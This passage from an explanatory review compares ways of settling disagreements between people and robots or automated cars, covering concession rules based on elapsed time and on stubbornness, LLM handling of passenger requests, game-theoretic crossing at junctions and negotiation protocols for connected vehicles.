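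The operators, who knew robots well, had mixed feelings. Eight found the override system more intrusive than negotiation, but only five found negotiation more intuitive, and four found the override system more intuitive. Some warned that a person concentrating on the task could miss the start of a negotiation, and one called the display too complex. At least four were in effect asking for operator leadership, because they wanted a more direct and immediate say, for instance by getting control as soon as they asked for it without giving the robot the same privilege.

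They also wanted the software to recognise that they were looking for the balls, so that they wouldn't have to defend the same choice repeatedly. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes software that uses the operator's state and intent to decide who should steer. It significantly reduced collisions and control conflicts compared with the same kind of override system. Recognising what the operator is doing may therefore prevent many of the disputes that would otherwise need negotiation. Neither experiment compared the two remedies.

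### Yielding to force instead of time

The Karlsruhe group's hospital robot walks with a patient who leans on its arm. If the patient wants to cut a corner and the robot's planned path keeps to the right, they can walk somewhere in between.

*Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* replaces elapsed time with an estimate of how stubborn the person is. For movement in one direction, the estimate is

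x = (force of the push / largest force considered) · (how closely the robot is following the person's wish)

Both factors run from 0 to 1. The robot then calculates an interaction value

I = −2 + 3x + L

where L is the utility that the robot is already giving up. It averages I over several time steps, rescales the result to get a new value of L, and sets its target utility to 1 − L. A target of 1 means that the robot keeps to its own path, and a target of 0 means that it moves entirely as the person wants. If the rescaling covers the full range of I, from −2 to 2, L settles at exactly x. A person who scores 0.5 for stubbornness then gets the robot to give up half of its utility.

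The test is a simulated walk along a corridor with a puddle. The person pushes sideways with a force of 3 newtons, then 4, then 5, and stops pushing after passing the puddle. The estimated stubbornness climbs to about 0.5, the robot's target falls to about 0.5, and the pair swerve by half a metre before returning to the robot's path. The force is scripted and doesn't respond to the swerve, so the simulation shows that the rule does what its designers intended, but not that people push harder when they are more determined.

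The second factor also contradicts the paper's assumption that people become more stubborn the further the robot departs from their wishes. When the robot ignores a person, the formula lowers its estimate of their stubbornness until they push harder. In the simulation, the estimate fell from about 0.4 to 0.33 when the robot failed to move as the person wanted.

This rule makes the robot much more responsive than time-based concession would. The robot gives way only while the person pushes and soon returns to its own path when the pushing stops, so its concessions are not standing offers. In simulations of an earlier version by Schneider and colleagues, a completely unyielding patient strayed 0.10 metres from their preferred path on average, while the robot strayed 0.35 metres from its own. A very compliant patient strayed 0.58 metres, and the robot 0.08 metres.

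This flexibility suits a walk, where the two can keep correcting their path, but with a choice between separate roads, the automation's offer would change in sudden steps as the driver's stubbornness rose. In the example conflict, the automation's second choice is worth 43 per cent of its first, so it would concede nothing to a driver with a stubbornness of 0.5. At 0.57 it would offer option 3, and at 0.86 it would offer the driver's favourite. A driver who discovered this could push hard at every junction and get their way immediately, whereas the time-based design at least makes a stubborn driver wait.

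Schneider, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid*, bring time back into the model in another form, as a term that grows the longer a person keeps pushing. Their device helps people out of bed. In simulation, they compared negotiation with a method in which the push directly bends the planned path. The simulated person's total effort, measured as force added up over time, was 15.6 newton-seconds with negotiation and 27 to 29 with the other method. This advantage depends on an assumption about how people push, which also made the other method swing back and forth. Schneider and colleagues plan to check the assumption in laboratory experiments. They expect that safety-critical and time-critical applications will most likely need to give one side final authority, and a decision at a junction is usually time-critical.

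### Cars that take spoken requests

Research on disagreements inside cars has mostly taken a different direction since the Karlsruhe simulator experiment. Language models let passengers tell a car what they want in ordinary speech, so a passenger could now give the sort of reason that the Karlsruhe models leave out.

Current systems make little use of such reasons to settle disputes. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model reduces each request to one of three instructions (drive faster, drive more carefully or stop) and asks the passenger to confirm it before the car acts. This can catch a misunderstanding, but it doesn't help if the car has understood the passenger correctly and has data that support a different action.

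In *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) go further by letting the software refuse or delay a request. Their system first estimates the probability that a passenger is asking the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. It refuses the request if the probability is at least 80 per cent, and holds it for clarification if it is between 20 and 80 per cent. For accepted requests, a second model predicts how nearby vehicles will move in the two seconds after each possible manoeuvre. In one case based on recorded traffic, a passenger asks to move left while another car is approaching in that lane. The software predicts a collision, waits 1.5 seconds and changes lanes.

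In simulated motorway merging, these predictions cut the collision rate from 26.0 to 2.4 per cent. The car did what the passenger wanted in 93 per cent of the trials with spoken-style commands. But the passengers were scripted, and the software had no preferred destination or route. It could object only for safety reasons, and it never offered a concession in exchange for one from the passenger. The new international rules divide decisions in a similar way, with the occupant choosing the route and the system deciding when a manoeuvre is safe.

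The evidence from real drivers concerns steering. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, strong resistance from the wheel left a driver feeling less understood. Participants in the Karlsruhe simulator reacted more favourably to a car that resisted, but the resistance appeared on a screen several seconds before the turn, and the car could still give way. No later experiment appears to have repeated the Karlsruhe test with new drivers.

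### When the human is driving another car

If a driver and their own automation can't agree, the worst likely result in the simulator is a longer wait. But when the human is driving a different car and both cars are approaching a crossing without traffic lights, they collide if neither yields. Game theorists call this situation chicken. Unlike in a war of attrition, holding out does almost no harm until the last moment, when it may lead to a fatal crash.

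An automated car therefore has to give way while it can still brake. Other drivers who know this can keep going, much as a patient driver can outwait the negotiating automation. They have even less reason to hold back than that driver does, because they lose nothing by forcing a stranger's car to stop.

The two sides also have no shared screen for making offers, so each has to interpret the other's movement. A car may slow down to give way or because its driver is reading a street sign. Slowing down also doesn't commit the driver to giving way, since they can accelerate again a second later.

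Even the leader-follower solution is hard to use between cars. A manufacturer can decide who leads inside a car, but Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) point out in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* that nobody has assigned these roles between cars. They simulated a car that had to change lanes next to another car. When both programs treated the same car as the leader, the two cars finished in an average of 4.9 or 6.3 seconds, depending on which one led. When each program treated its own car as the leader, the average was 9.9 seconds, close to the 10 seconds that counted as failure. When each program treated the other car as the leader, both cars tried to give way and neither finished.

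Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, have the automated car plan for both drivers at once. The software gives each a cost that combines safety, comfort and travel time, and rules out pairs of movements that would make the cars collide. For each remaining pair, it calculates

J = the most the automated car could gain by changing only its own movement + the most the other driver could gain by changing only theirs

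If J is zero, neither side has a reason to change, and the pair is an equilibrium. The software searches for such a pair and then carries out its own half. It finds one in under 50 milliseconds, but it checks only a random sample of alternatives, so it could miss a better one.

Naidja and colleagues tried this on a test track near Versailles with an automated Renault Zoé and a car driven by a person. The two cars came from opposite directions and both turned left. In one run, the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed after the other car had left the shared area. In the other, it crossed first while the human driver was still some way off. These runs show that the method works in a real vehicle, but the researchers didn't compare it with another design. The human driver also never saw the plan the software had made for them. Either order of crossing can be an equilibrium, so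 a driver could reasonably expect the opposite of what the software planned.

Cars with radio links can avoid some of this guesswork. In *CoLMDriver* (2025), automated cars negotiate with each other in ordinary language. *Negotiation-Based Conflict Resolution for Connected Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Deng, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter protocol of requests and responses. In its example, an automated car is trying to join a main road between a human-driven car and the automated car following that one. All three broadcast their positions, speeds and the limits of their likely acceleration, but only the automated cars negotiate.

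The merging car first calculates whether it could merge safely without help, whatever the other cars did. If it couldn't, it sends the second automated car a request, but only if that car's help would be enough however the human driver behaved within the assumed limits. The request contains a range of times for the merge. The second car calculates when it could arrive while keeping a safe distance from the human-driven car, even if that car slowed as sharply as the limits allow. It then accepts, refuses or suggests a time that works for both cars.

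Deng and colleagues tested the protocol in one simulated merge, using speeds recorded from real vehicles on a rural highway. The merging car joined the road after 4.5 seconds with negotiation and after 5.4 seconds without it, because it then had to go behind the second car. Negotiation delayed the second car by only 0.1 seconds. The reply depends on whether the manoeuvre is possible, not on how much either car would lose by it, so there is no concession curve or war of attrition. The human driver takes no part in the agreement, and the software treats them as a source of uncertainty.

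Neither study can show whether a driver and their own car should decide as equals. Two cars at a junction can both go where they want, one slightly after the other, whereas a driver and their automation have to take the same road. Deciding who crosses first also doesn't involve combining what each side knows about the roads. Neither study measured how people felt about the result, or compared negotiation to having either the occupant or the automation always decide.

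Deng and colleagues' rule for when to send a request could still be useful inside a car. Before starting a dispute, the automation could check whether its objection might change the outcome, and not object if the roads were nearly equal or too little time remained. That would address one of the Birmingham operators' main complaints, that they had to negotiate too often.
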